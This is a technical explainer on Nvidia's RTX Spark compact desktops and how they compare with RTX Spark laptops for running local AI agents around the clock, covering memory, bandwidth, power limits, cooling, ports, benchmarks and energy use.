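# RTX Spark compact desktops for always-on local AI agents

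## What are the RTX Spark compact desktops?

RTX Spark compact desktops are small Windows PCs, about one litre in volume, with no built-in screen, keyboard or battery. They use Nvidia's N1X chip, which combines an Arm-based processor and a Blackwell graphics processor in a single package. The first went on sale on 18 November 2026, about a month after laptops with the same chip. On its product page, Nvidia promotes the laptops as slim machines with all-day batteries and the desktops as machines that "run agents around the clock".

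An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools, files and apps. The user states a task, the model picks a first step, such as opening the mailbox, and the software performs it and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model judges the task finished. In the "Sunday Reset" example in NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026), the user asks an agent to sort a cluttered inbox into what needs attention now, what can wait and what to skip. The example uses Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research. Hermes and the open-source project OpenClaw are the two agents that appear most often in NVIDIA's material. An always-on agent works or waits for tasks day and night without a person at the machine.

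### Makers and models

Nvidia's launch post, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026), lists ASUS, Dell and MSI as the three makers with desktops ready on the first day. The ASUS ProArt GR1X has a volume of 1.1 litres (Stegmüller, 2026, *ASUS ProArt GR1X*), and the MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ has a volume of 1.3 litres. Windows Central reviewed the GR1X on launch day in *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC* (Hunt and Bowden, 2026), and the German site ComputerBase reviewed the EdgeMesa the same day in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (Timm).

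Dell's model is harder to identify because Walker named only the company. When the desktop appeared around the Computex trade show in June, *Dell's new XPS RTX Spark Desktop* (Allan, 2026) and Notebookcheck (2026) both called it the XPS RTX Spark Desktop, though Dell may have changed the name since. Notebookcheck described a box similar to Apple's Mac Studio, with an SD card reader that rival RTX Spark designs lacked.

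Walker listed desktops from Acer, GIGABYTE, HP and Microsoft as still to come. Acer had shown a concept desktop in September, and Microsoft's machine is the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box. GIGABYTE's is the one-litre AI TOP AERO. Its stated launch date was 11 November, but three days later TechRadar's *Gigabyte unveils its Nvidia Spark-powered AI workstation* still gave no price, and a week after the stated date Nvidia still described GIGABYTE's mini PC as "coming soon". Walker's list of desktop makers does not include Lenovo, which makes RTX Spark laptops.

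### From June to November

Nvidia announced RTX Spark on 1 June 2026 at its GTC Taipei event. NVIDIA (2026) promised laptops and compact desktops "this fall" from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, with Acer and GIGABYTE to follow.

At IFA, the consumer electronics show held in Berlin in early September, Nvidia narrowed that to a month, writing in its post for the show that new compact RTX Spark PCs were "coming in October". TechSpot also reported, in *Nvidia RTX Spark laptops, desktops arrive in October from six manufacturers* (2026), that Nvidia had confirmed both laptops and desktops for October. ASUS had the GR1X on show, but Rißka (2026), in *Asus × RTX Spark im Hands-on*, reported only that it would arrive in the autumn.

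Only the laptops launched in October. Preorders opened on 7 October, with the first deliveries due on the 16th (Roach, 2026, *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*). *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026), published the same day, listed models including Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, the ASUS ProArt P16, the MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+, the HP OmniBook Ultra 16 and Dell's XPS 16. The desktops had only new product details. By 13 October, the GR1X had a listed weight, power brick and rough shipping window, but still no price (Amir, 2026, *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field*). The 18 November release therefore met the schedule Nvidia gave in June but was a few weeks later than the one it gave in September.

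### The chip

RTX Spark is Nvidia's first complete platform for Windows PCs, as Timm explained in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, a review of the first laptops. The N1X provides both the main processor and the graphics processor, whereas until this year a Windows PC with Nvidia graphics needed a main processor from Intel or AMD.

The main processor has 20 Arm cores, from the family of designs that also runs nearly all smartphones. Ten are fast Cortex-X925 cores, and ten are slower Cortex-A725 cores that use less power. Nvidia developed the processor with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. Most Windows programs exist in versions for Intel and AMD processors, and an Arm machine has to translate those versions as they run, which slows them down. Adobe Illustrator's new Arm version is up to 30% faster than the translated one, according to Nvidia's figures in Walker's post.

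The graphics processor has 6,144 CUDA cores, small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and tensor cores, which handle the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. Nvidia's data-center chips also use the Blackwell architecture. The largest of them, the Blackwell Ultra, has about four times as many CUDA cores, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts RTX Spark processor for Windows laptops, compact desktops* (2026). CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for computing on its graphics processors. Much AI software supports CUDA first and other platforms later, if at all, so a small Windows PC that runs CUDA natively appeals to developers.

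A connection called NVLink-C2C joins the two processors. Nvidia says, in a description carried in the Swiss reseller Dalco's *NVIDIA DGX™ Spark*, that the link has five times the bandwidth of fifth-generation PCIe, which normally connects a desktop PC to its graphics card, and that it gives both processors one coherent memory. "Coherent" means that when one processor changes a value in memory, the other can read the new value without data being copied back and forth.

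That description concerns an older product, but the RTX Spark desktops share its design. The design first reached the market in 2025 as the GB10 chip in the DGX Spark, a Linux mini PC that Nvidia aims at AI developers. The top RTX Spark chip is the same GB10, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark*. Nvidia's specifications for the DGX Spark include the same 20 Arm cores, 128 GB of memory and a case of just over 1.1 litres. A compact desktop with the full memory is therefore roughly a DGX Spark running Windows. Nvidia documents the DGX Spark more fully, so its specifications are useful for judging the newer machines.

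Laptop makers can also buy a reduced N1X with 18 processor cores and 5,120 CUDA cores. Timm reported that Nvidia allows only the full chip in the desktops and lets it draw more power. Makers can choose how much memory to include, from 24 to 128 GB.

### Why shared memory matters for language models

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer has to keep the parameters in memory it can read quickly. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, has 30 billion parameters. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters and run it. A model that runs on the user's own computer is called a local model. A service such as ChatGPT instead runs its model in a data center, so the user's text is sent there and the reply is sent back.

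The memory a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits each one occupies. Developers commonly release parameters as 16-bit numbers, or two bytes each, so a model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 GB. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but loses some accuracy. At four bits per parameter, the same model fits into 60 GB. The table shows this calculation for a model of that size and for two models that Nvidia mentioned in its IFA post.

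| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| A 120-billion-parameter model | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |

These are minimums. Four-bit formats also store scaling factors, which add about half a bit per parameter in Nvidia's NVFP4 format. Windows and its programs need memory as well.

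In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, which is fast but rather small. A GeForce RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, has 32 GB. A larger model spills over into the PC's main memory, and then either data has to move over the relatively slow PCIe connection or the slower main processor has to do part of the work. The N1X has unified memory, which lets its graphics processor work on data anywhere in the pool it shares with the main processor. A one-litre box with 128 GB can therefore hold a model too large for the graphics card in a gaming PC that is much bigger and uses more power.

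Nvidia's standard claim is that RTX Spark runs models with 120 billion parameters. The arithmetic supports this for a machine with 128 GB of memory, but not for the 64 GB version of MSI's EdgeMesa, where a 60 GB model would leave almost nothing for Windows. DeepSeek v4 Flash is too big even for the 128 GB version, so Nvidia lists it for a pair of DGX Sparks. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters (13 billion of 284 billion) for each piece of text it produces. This saves a lot of computing but no memory, because the next piece of text may need different parameters.

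Those pieces of text are tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is often part of a word, so a model might split "unattended" into "un", "attend" and "ed". The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. For an agent, it has to hold the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of every step so far. In June Nvidia claimed a context of up to 1 million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words, for a 120-billion-parameter model on RTX Spark. The software keeps intermediate results in memory for each token of context, and the space these take varies greatly between models. Nvidia's claim can therefore be true of one 120-billion-parameter model but not of another that needs more memory per token.

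A model that fits into memory can still run slowly. The chip first processes the prompt, then generates the output token by token. During generation, it has to read every parameter it uses from memory for each new token, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second. Nvidia gives 273 GB per second for the DGX Spark, half of what The Decoder cites for Apple's M4 Max chip. At that rate, a four-bit Qwen3.8-27B, with 13.5 GB to read each time, could produce at most about 20 tokens a second, unless the software gets several tokens out of one reading. A mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters would have only 6.5 GB to read and could in principle run twice as fast, so such models suit this kind of machine well if they fit into memory.

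### What "1 petaflop" means

Nvidia says RTX Spark delivers "up to 1 petaflop" of AI performance, or a million billion arithmetic operations per second. That figure depends on two conditions that are missing from the headline.

One condition is the number format. Nvidia's product page labels the figure FP4, a four-bit format that can represent only 16 values. Blackwell chips compute directly with FP4 numbers and process far more of them per second than 16-bit numbers. This condition is fairly reasonable, since people who run large models at home tend to quantize them to about four bits anyway.

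The other is sparsity. If half of the parameters in every small group are zero, the tensor cores can skip those multiplications, which doubles the theoretical rate. The RTX Spark page doesn't mention sparsity, but The Decoder reported that the petaflop figure assumes it, and Nvidia's footnote to the same number for the DGX Spark reads "Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature" (TOPS are trillions of operations per second). A model benefits only if its developers have pruned it to fit this pattern, and few of the open-weight models that people download have been pruned this way. For the rest, the theoretical maximum is about half a petaflop.

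The advertised petaflop peak matters mainly for prompt processing and image generation, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and has little effect on how fast a model generates text. Fast prompt processing is still useful for agents, which take in a lot of text for each sentence they produce. But the petaflop figure is little help in comparing RTX Spark machines, because Nvidia advertises the same peak for the whole platform, although the chip may draw 140 watts in a desktop and at most 80 in a laptop.

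## How does their hardware differ from that of the RTX Spark laptops?

According to Timm, the platform itself differs only in the thermal design power (TDP) of the N1X chip, which may be up to 140 watts in a mini PC and up to 80 watts in a laptop. TDP is the sustained heat that a chip's cooling must handle. Because a chip turns practically all of its electricity into heat, TDP also limits how much power it can draw for long stretches. The main processor and the graphics processor share that power. The other differences between the desktops and laptops come from what the makers build around the chip.

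A limit that is 75% higher does not make the chip 75% faster. The power a processor spends on switching its transistors is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage and f the clock speed. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage as well. If the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of the clock speed, and 1.75 times the power buys only about 1.2 times the speed. Nvidia's own estimate, which Timm passes on, is up to 15% more performance. The extra watts do not raise the memory bandwidth, so they should do little for text generation.

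### Chip versions

The RTX Spark desktops now on sale use the full N1X chip. Nvidia requires this of desktops, and the full chip is the only one mentioned in ASUS's launch press release, carried in TechPowerUp's *ASUS Announces Availability of the ProArt GR1X*, and on MSI's product page, *EdgeMesa N AIシリーズ*. In late August it had looked as if desktop makers, like laptop makers, would be able to choose the reduced N1X. Alderson (2026), in *ProArt GR1X*, wrote that the ASUS mini PC would come with a choice of RTX Spark chips, including, according to leaks, the 18-core version. The pre-launch specifications in ASUS's *ProArt GR1X Mini PC* were consistent with this, listing "up to" 20 processor cores and "up to" 6,144 graphics cores. Alderson also noticed that ASUS no longer advertised 140 watts for the GR1X, but the launch release gives that figure again.

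Only laptop buyers therefore need to check the core count. Some laptops have the same core counts as the desktops. Quijano (2026) reported in *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark* that the ASUS ProArt P16 tested by the market research firm Jon Peddie Research had the full chip.

### How a one-litre case gets rid of 140 watts

The GR1X measures 150 × 150 × 51 mm, or about 1.15 litres. If the air leaves the case 20 °C warmer than it entered, the fans must move nearly 6 litres of air per second to remove 140 watts of heat, which is about five times the volume of the case. Removing a laptop's 80 watts would take a little over 3 litres per second.

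The heat first has to move from the chip, which is a few centimetres across, to a surface large enough for the air to pick it up. The GR1X does this with four heat pipes, which are sealed metal tubes with a little liquid inside. The liquid evaporates near the chip, and the vapour flows to the cooler end, where it condenses and gives up its heat. A porous lining then draws the liquid back. A heat pipe moves far more heat than a solid copper rod of the same thickness. Two fans blow air between thin metal fins at the cool end. TechPowerUp lists 57 fins, 218 fan blades and seven fan speed levels, but the number of blades doesn't show how well the cooler works.

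MSI's EdgeMesa has a slightly larger aluminium case and adds a vapor chamber, a flat, hollow plate that works like a heat pipe. Its shape lets it cover the whole chip and spread the heat sideways before the rest of the cooler carries it away. Timm also lists heat pipes and two fans.

In its launch release, ASUS presents cooling as the reason its machine can host agents day and night. MSI does the same in a press release carried by Hartware's *MSI stellt Details zur EdgeMesa N AI+ Serie vor* (2026), and adds that the EdgeMesa holds 140 watts steadily. A cooler that can handle 140 watts for an hour can normally do so for a week, because temperatures level off well before the hour is up. A TDP figure doesn't indicate how long the fans will last, though, and a fan that never stops runs 8,760 hours a year, about four times as long as one in a PC used for eight hours each working day.

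A laptop has less room for cooling. The P16 is 12.9 mm thick, according to CGMagazine's *ASUS ProArt P16, P14, And GR1X Bring RTX Spark AI Power* (2026), a quarter of the GR1X's height. Its fans and fins have to be flat and leave room for the battery. The user's hands also rest on the surface above them, so the case has to stay cooler than a mini PC's.

### The ASUS desktop and laptop side by side

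ASUS uses the same chip in two ProArt machines, the GR1X desktop and the P16 laptop, so comparing them shows what one maker changes between the two designs.

| | ProArt GR1X (desktop) | ProArt P16 (laptop) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power limit (TDP) | 140 W | Up to 80 W |
| Memory | 64 or 128 GB | 64 GB as tested; platform maximum 128 GB |
| Storage | Two M.2 slots; 1 or 2 TB in 64 GB versions | 1 TB as tested |
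| Wired network | 10-gigabit Ethernet | None |
| USB | Four USB-C | Three USB-C (USB4), one USB-A |
| Other connections | HDMI 2.1, lock slot | HDMI, SD card reader, audio jack |
| Screen | None; drives up to four 4K monitors | 16-inch OLED, 3K or 4K; HDMI for a monitor |
| Battery | None | 99 Wh |
| Power supply | 180 W over USB-C | 140 W |
| Weight | 1.48 kg | 1.77 kg |

The laptop's 140 watts must power the whole machine, including the screen and battery charging, while the desktop allows 140 watts for the chip alone. The GR1X's 180-watt input leaves about 40 watts for the drives, the network and any USB devices.

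The GR1X has no screen, keyboard or battery, but it weighs 1.48 kg, the same as ASUS's smaller laptop, the ProArt P14, which has a 90 Wh battery.

### What 10-gigabit Ethernet is for

Both the GR1X and the EdgeMesa have a network port that carries 10 gigabits per second, ten times the speed of the Ethernet port on most PCs. Its clearest use is copying models from other computers. A four-bit, 120-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB (480 gigabits), which would take 8 minutes to copy over a 1-gigabit connection and 48 seconds over a 10-gigabit one. Real transfers take a little longer because the network adds addresses and checks to every packet of data.

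The faster time is possible only if the other computer and the network switch between the two also have 10-gigabit ports, which many home routers lack. The port also doesn't speed up downloads over a slower internet connection. The same file takes 32 minutes to download over a 250-megabit connection.

When MSI showed the EdgeMesa in June, it recommended the port for large data sets and low-latency networking, in a press release carried in Hartware's *MSI stellt auf der COMPUTEX 2026 den EdgeMesa N AI+ Mini-PC* (2026). The port would help a video editor whose footage sits on a shared drive, or an agent that has to search that drive. It makes no difference to ordinary conversation with an agent, because a model that writes 60 tokens a second produces only a few hundred bytes of text a second, which any Wi-Fi connection can carry to the owner's phone or laptop.

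The EdgeMesa also supports Nvidia's Personal AI Router (PAIR), which groups compatible machines on a network and distributes AI requests among those with capacity. Two desktops could answer two requests at once. PAIR sends each whole request to a single machine, so it doesn't combine the machines' memory to hold a bigger model. Its traffic is mostly text.

The P16 has no Ethernet socket. Its owner can use Wi-Fi or plug an adapter into one of the USB4 ports.

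### The ports reviewers complained about

Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, liked the GR1X's speed but criticised its "odd port selection". According to ASUS's specifications, the front has only a power button, and the back has four USB-C ports, HDMI, Ethernet and a lock slot. The machine has no USB-A port, card reader or headphone socket.

This is awkward for a desktop, which has no keyboard or mouse of its own. Many wired keyboards, and most receivers for wireless ones, still have the older USB-A plug, so a new owner may need an adapter before using the computer. With four monitors connected, one uses HDMI and three use USB-C ports. If the computer draws power through the fourth USB-C port, no USB port is left, and the owner needs a hub or a monitor with its own USB sockets.

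ASUS's ProArt P16 laptop has a better selection of ports than its ProArt desktop, the GR1X. Quijano called the P16's selection "generous", and its USB4 ports can run at 40 gigabits per second, twice the rate of those on the GR1X. The laptop also has an SD card slot, which the desktop lacks, so photographers can insert a camera's card directly.

The EdgeMesa is no better in this respect. HardverFokusz.hu's *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+* (2026) lists four USB-C ports and one HDMI output, and Timm found every connection at the rear. That keeps cables out of sight on a machine its owner seldom touches, but makes plugging in a memory stick a nuisance.

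Quijano's main complaint about the P16's hardware was its screen. OLED panels can flicker at low brightness, and ASUS's fix is to keep the Windows brightness setting above 60% and dim the screen with a slider in a separate app. The keyboard's brightness keys change the Windows setting, so using them to dim the screen can undo this fix. Desktop buyers choose their own monitor and can avoid the problem.

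### What owners can upgrade

Makers solder the N1X's memory in place in both desktops and laptops, so memory is the one choice a buyer cannot change later.

Not all of that memory is available to a model. A paid article that MSI (2026) placed on ComputerBase lists how much memory each version of the platform can reserve for the graphics processor. With 64 GB in the machine, the default is 30 GB, and the owner can raise it to 48 GB. With 128 GB, the default is 62 GB and the maximum is 96 GB, though the graphics processor can in theory use another 16 GB. The last 16 GB are always reserved for the main processor. The laptops divide their memory similarly. On the 64 GB P16, Quijano found 31.8 GB reserved for the graphics processor at the recommended setting.

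A 60 GB model just fits in the default share of a 128 GB machine's memory, but an agent with a long context also needs working memory, so the owner would probably want to increase that share.

Storage is easier to change. Both desktops use M.2 drives, which are SSDs on small circuit boards that plug into a slot. The EdgeMesa has one slot, under a base held by four Phillips screws. Timm noted that one screw has a seal that must be broken to replace the drive. The slot accepts only 2242 drives, which are 22 mm wide and 42 mm long, while desktop PCs usually take drives 80 mm long. The largest 2242 drives on sale hold 4 TB. The 64 GB version comes with 1 TB and can be upgraded to 4 TB, but the 128 GB version already has a 4 TB drive and has no slot for a second.

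The GR1X has two drive slots, so an owner can add a second drive without disturbing the Windows installation on the first. The extra space helps people who keep many models, because a 1 TB drive holds at most 16 files of 60 GB each, and fewer if it also holds Windows and the owner's documents.

ASUS says the slots support PCIe 5.0, the latest generation of drive connection in common use, but at least one US shop lists the 2 TB version with a PCIe 4.0 drive. The difference is small in practice. A good PCIe 4.0 drive reads about 7 GB per second, so it loads a 60 GB model in roughly nine seconds. Even an external drive on one of the 20-gigabit USB-C ports could load it in under half a minute. An always-on agent can keep its model in memory for days, so loading time matters even less than on a laptop that is shut down every night.

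### What matters for running day and night

A laptop can also run around the clock if it stays plugged in and doesn't go to sleep. The desktop's higher power limit helps when an agent runs heavy workloads for long periods. An agent that spends most of the night waiting for an email won't come near 80 watts, let alone 140, so the laptop and desktop will do that job equally well.

Wired networking is useful for an unattended machine because a cable is less prone to interference and dropped connections than Wi-Fi. Even 1-gigabit Ethernet would provide that benefit, and a laptop can get it with a cheap adapter. The GR1X's lock slot is also a small advantage when nobody is watching, because a security cable makes it harder to carry off a 1.5 kg box that holds someone's files and passwords.

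Of the laptop parts the desktops lack, only the battery would help them stay on. If the power fails, a mini PC stops immediately and its agent loses any unsaved work. The P16's 99 Wh battery would run its chip for about an hour and a quarter at the full 80 watts, somewhat less with the screen on, and much longer if the agent is mostly waiting. The router will probably have lost power too, so the agent could keep working with files on the laptop but couldn't fetch mail or open websites. Desktop owners can buy an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that sits between the wall socket and the PC, and connect the router to it as well.

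Lithium-ion batteries age faster when they stay full and warm, as a laptop's battery would if the laptop were always plugged in and its chip ran all night. Laptop makers often provide a setting that slows this aging by stopping the charge at around 80%, but the laptop then runs for less time in a power cut.

Most of the remaining differences exist because a desktop doesn't need to be portable. The desktops have no built-in screen or keyboard, but an agent doesn't need either, and its owner can check on it from another computer. They also support four monitors, which is useful to a person working at the machine but not to an agent running unattended overnight.

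## How much faster are they than the laptops?

The desktops appear to be roughly 15 to 22% faster than the laptops at work that keeps the graphics processor busy, such as generating images, but they should be hardly any faster at writing text. Timm reports Nvidia's estimate of "up to" 15%, while Hunt and Bowden of Windows Central saw AI image generation run nearly 22% faster on the ASUS GR1X. At that rate, a batch of images that takes a laptop 60 seconds would take the desktop about 49. Bithrey also found the GR1X's graphics faster than those of any RTX Spark laptop.

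### How the laptop's power limit changes the result

A 22% gain is more than Nvidia promises but physically plausible. Power grows roughly with the cube of clock speed, so a 140-watt chip should run about 21% faster than an 80-watt one. The graphics processor alone can gain more, because it shares the power budget with the main processor. If the main processor needs 20 watts in both machines, the graphics processor gets 120 watts in the desktop and 60 in the laptop, and its gain rises to 26%. Nvidia's lower estimate would make sense if the last few percent of clock speed took more power than the cube rule implies, as often happens near a chip's limit.

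Laptops also vary in their power limits. ASCII.jp's *TDP 140WのデスクトップPC版RTX Sparkの性能をTDP 45W〜80WのノートPC版と比較、真価は電力制限で変わる!?* compares the GR1X with the laptop version of the chip at 45 to 80 watts. The desktop's speed advantage, as estimated by the cube rule, varies widely across that range.

| Laptop's power limit | Desktop's power advantage | Estimated speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80 W | 1.75 times | 21% |
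| 60 W | 2.3 times | 33% |
| 45 W | 3.1 times | 46% |

By this estimate, the desktop's lead over an 80-watt laptop is about the same as the 80-watt laptop's lead over a 45-watt one. A buyer who needs a portable machine can therefore get much of the extra speed from a better-cooled laptop. The first row applies to Timm's comparison of a 128 GB EdgeMesa with the ASUS ProArt P16 laptop, whose chip can use up to 80 watts.

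Software can also distort a comparison. Łysoń (2026), in *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje*, notes that updates to inference engines, the programs that run the models, can change performance considerably. The desktops came out nearly five weeks after the first laptops, so if a reviewer compares an October laptop result with a November desktop result, some of the difference may come from updates that would speed up the laptop too. A fair test uses the same model file and engine version on both machines.

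### Why text generation gains so little

Because the chip has to read the model's active parameters again for each new token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Łysoń gives the GR1X's memory bandwidth as up to 300 GB per second, about 10% more than Nvidia's figure for the DGX Spark. Timm says the power limit is the only platform difference between the desktops and laptops, so a laptop with the full chip should have the same maximum bandwidth.

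The table applies the formula to models stored at four bits per parameter. The last column gives the time needed to write 2,000 tokens. A model that reasons at length can easily write that many before it answers.

| Model | Data read per token | Ceiling at 300 GB/s | Time for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, 5 billion parameters used per token | 2.5 GB | 120 tokens/s | 17 seconds |
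| Mixture-of-experts, 13 billion used per token | 6.5 GB | 46 tokens/s | 43 seconds |
| Dense, 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 22 tokens/s | 1½ minutes |
| Dense, 70 billion | 35 GB | 8.6 tokens/s | Nearly 4 minutes |

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the table would be tiresomely slow, even though it fits easily into a 128 GB machine. An agent makes the wait longer because it may call the model dozens of times in one task.

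These are calculated ceilings for a single conversation, and real speeds are lower. The scaling factors in Nvidia's NVFP4 format lower each ceiling by about 11%. Memory also rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth.

A long context slows generation further, because the chip has to read the stored results for all the earlier tokens as well as the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 80 layers, and each layer stores two sets of 1,024 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 0.33 MB per token, or 10.5 GB for a context of 32,000 tokens. The chip then has to read 45.5 GB for each new token instead of 35 GB, and the ceiling falls from 8.6 tokens per second to 6.6. Fast models lose proportionally more speed. Reading 2.5 GB of stored context would halve the ceiling for the model in the first row, to 60 tokens per second.

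Extra power does little to speed up text generation, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the model generates text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. At four bits, a parameter occupies half a byte, so the chip performs about four operations for every byte it reads. At 300 GB per second, that is about 1.2 trillion operations per second, whatever the size of the model. The chip's theoretical FP4 maximum without sparsity is about 500 trillion. Many programs first convert the parameters to 16-bit numbers, which lowers the maximum, but memory bandwidth is still the limit.

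Software can get past the ceiling, on laptops as well as desktops, by producing more than one token each time the chip reads the model's parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts three of them, one reading of its parameters has produced at least three tokens. When several agents share a model, the chip can also read each parameter once and apply it to every agent's next token. Four agents sharing a dense model could together get nearly four times as many tokens per second as one agent, though none of them would run faster than it would alone.

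A high token rate isn't always what the owner needs. Łysoń gives the example of one computer that generates 40 tokens per second and another that generates 15 but can run a larger model, which solves a problem the smaller one can't. Łysoń therefore built a benchmark that also checks whether the answers are right and the generated code works. The owner of an RTX Spark desktop faces the same trade-off when choosing a model. With 300 GB per second of memory bandwidth, the desktop can read at most 7.5 GB per token at 40 tokens per second, or 15 billion parameters at four bits. At 15 tokens per second, the limit is 40 billion.

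### Where the extra power helps

When a model processes a prompt, all of the prompt's tokens already exist, so the software can handle them in large batches, and the chip reads each parameter only once per batch. With a dense model, a batch of about 400 tokens is enough for arithmetic to limit the speed, since 400 times 1.2 trillion operations is close to the theoretical 500 trillion. An agent that opens a few files has to process thousands of tokens, so it should benefit from the desktop's higher clock speeds. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches, because each parameter is used for only some of the tokens.

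Image generation is an even clearer case. The usual method, diffusion, starts with random noise and removes it over a number of steps, processing the whole image at once in each step. FLUX, one of the models that ASUS supports in its MuseTree app, divides an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches, so it uses each parameter it reads in many calculations. Hunt and Bowden's 22% gain therefore comes from a task that suits the desktop especially well, and is a poor guide to the gain for an agent that mostly reads and writes text.

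How much an agent gains depends on how it spends its time. Suppose that a laptop takes 10 seconds to read a document and another 10 to write a summary. If the desktop reads 15% faster and writes at the same speed, the job takes 18.7 seconds instead of 20, an overall gain of 7%. In general,

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the laptop's time that goes into computation and s is the desktop's speedup in that part.

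| Share of time spent on computation | Overall gain if computation is 15% faster | Overall gain if it is 22% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 4% |
| 50% | 7% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% | 17% |
| 100% | 15% | 22% |

Agents often belong near the top of this table. They spend much of their time waiting for websites and other programs, and more power or bandwidth doesn't shorten that wait. Many inference engines also keep the results for the unchanged part of a prompt, so after the first step an agent needs to process only the new text. An agent that must read a different long document at every step belongs nearer the bottom.

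Even the full 15% gain is less useful overnight than it is to someone waiting at the desk for each image. An eight-hour job would finish about an hour earlier, probably while its owner was still asleep.

### Benchmark scores for the EdgeMesa

*The Era of the AI Super-Desktop Has Arrived* (Ackerman, 2026) includes scores for a 128 GB EdgeMesa. Ackerman also writes for the news site of Micro Center, a retailer that sells RTX Spark desktops.

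| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Geekbench 7, one processor core | 2,620 |
| Geekbench 7, all processor cores | 23,193 |
| Geekbench 7, graphics processor (CUDA) | 189,491 |
| Geekbench AI, single precision | 1,680 |
| Geekbench AI, half precision | 3,309 |
| Geekbench AI, quantized | 6,428 |

The single-core score should be about the same on a well-cooled laptop, because one core needs only a small part of 80 watts. The desktop can gain more when all 20 cores or the whole graphics processor is busy.

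Geekbench AI scores almost double each time the number of bits per number is halved, from 32 (single precision) to 16 (half precision) to 8 (quantized). The extra 60 watts can't make nearly as much difference, and laptop owners can use the smaller formats too. Geekbench AI runs fairly small models for jobs such as recognising objects in pictures, so its scores can't be converted to tokens per second for a large language model.

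In the game Cyberpunk 2077, Ackerman measured about 66 frames per second at 1900 × 1200, with medium ray tracing and Nvidia's DLSS upscaling. With frame generation, which uses AI to insert three frames for each one the game renders, the figure rose to 220, of which about 55 were rendered. In its launch post, Nvidia promises more than 50% quicker turnaround on everyday H.264 video in Adobe Premiere. That gain comes from a software update and doesn't measure how the desktops compare with the laptops.

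### Heat and noise over long periods

The desktop's advantage may grow during work that lasts for hours. After Nvidia's June presentation, StorageReview asked how the desktop's sustained performance would compare with the laptops', since it should have far more room for cooling than a 14 mm notebook.

A short benchmark can miss the difference because the laptop's cooler takes time to heat up. Suppose the chip produces 80 watts of heat, but the cooler can remove only 70 and contains 300 grams of aluminium. The extra 10 watts would warm the aluminium by one degree about every 27 seconds, so a 30 °C rise would take more than 13 minutes, and longer in practice because a hotter cooler sheds more heat. A five-minute test would end long before the chip had to slow down, but an agent working through a folder of documents overnight would run at the lower speed for most of the night.

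Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* covers a week of use, and Łysoń used a 64 GB GR1X for several days. Ordinary use is a much easier test than a week under load, because a reviewer's PC has long idle periods in which to cool down. Problems such as slowly growing memory use or a driver that crashes every few days may also not appear.

Noise matters more for a machine that runs at night, especially in a bedroom or a small flat. According to Timm, the EdgeMesa's cooler is designed to be quiet, but this is a goal, not a measurement. The GR1X launch release, carried by TechPowerUp, gives neither a noise level nor a temperature.

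A common engineering rule is that a fan's sound power rises with about the fifth power of its speed. If the chip in a desktop drew 80 watts instead of 140, the fans could turn about 43% more slowly for the same air temperature and be about 12 decibels quieter. People hear a drop of 10 decibels as roughly half as loud. Running the desktop at a laptop's power level would barely slow an agent that mostly generates text, and would make the desktop much easier to sleep next to. Buyers can't use the rule to determine whether a desktop is louder than a laptop, because larger fans can move the same amount of air more quietly.

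### Electricity use

The desktops' extra speed takes a lot of energy. If a job takes a laptop one hour at 80 watts, its chip uses 80 watt-hours. A desktop that is 15% faster finishes in 52 minutes, but at 140 watts its chip uses 122 watt-hours, about 50% more. If the desktop is 22% faster, its chip uses 115 watt-hours. These figures apply when both chips run at their limits throughout, which is realistic for image generation but much less so for writing text.

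A chip running constantly at 140 watts would use 1,226 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 701 at 80 watts. Few agents keep a chip that busy. For most of them, the machine's idle power has more effect on the total, and the TDP doesn't indicate idle power. A desktop that ran at 140 watts for two hours a day and idled at 20 watts for the other 22 would use 280 watt-hours a day working and 440 idling. Every 10 watts of idle draw adds 88 kilowatt-hours a year, so a measurement of idle power at the wall socket would be useful to a buyer who plans to leave the machine on.

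## Why run an AI agent on a desktop that stays on?

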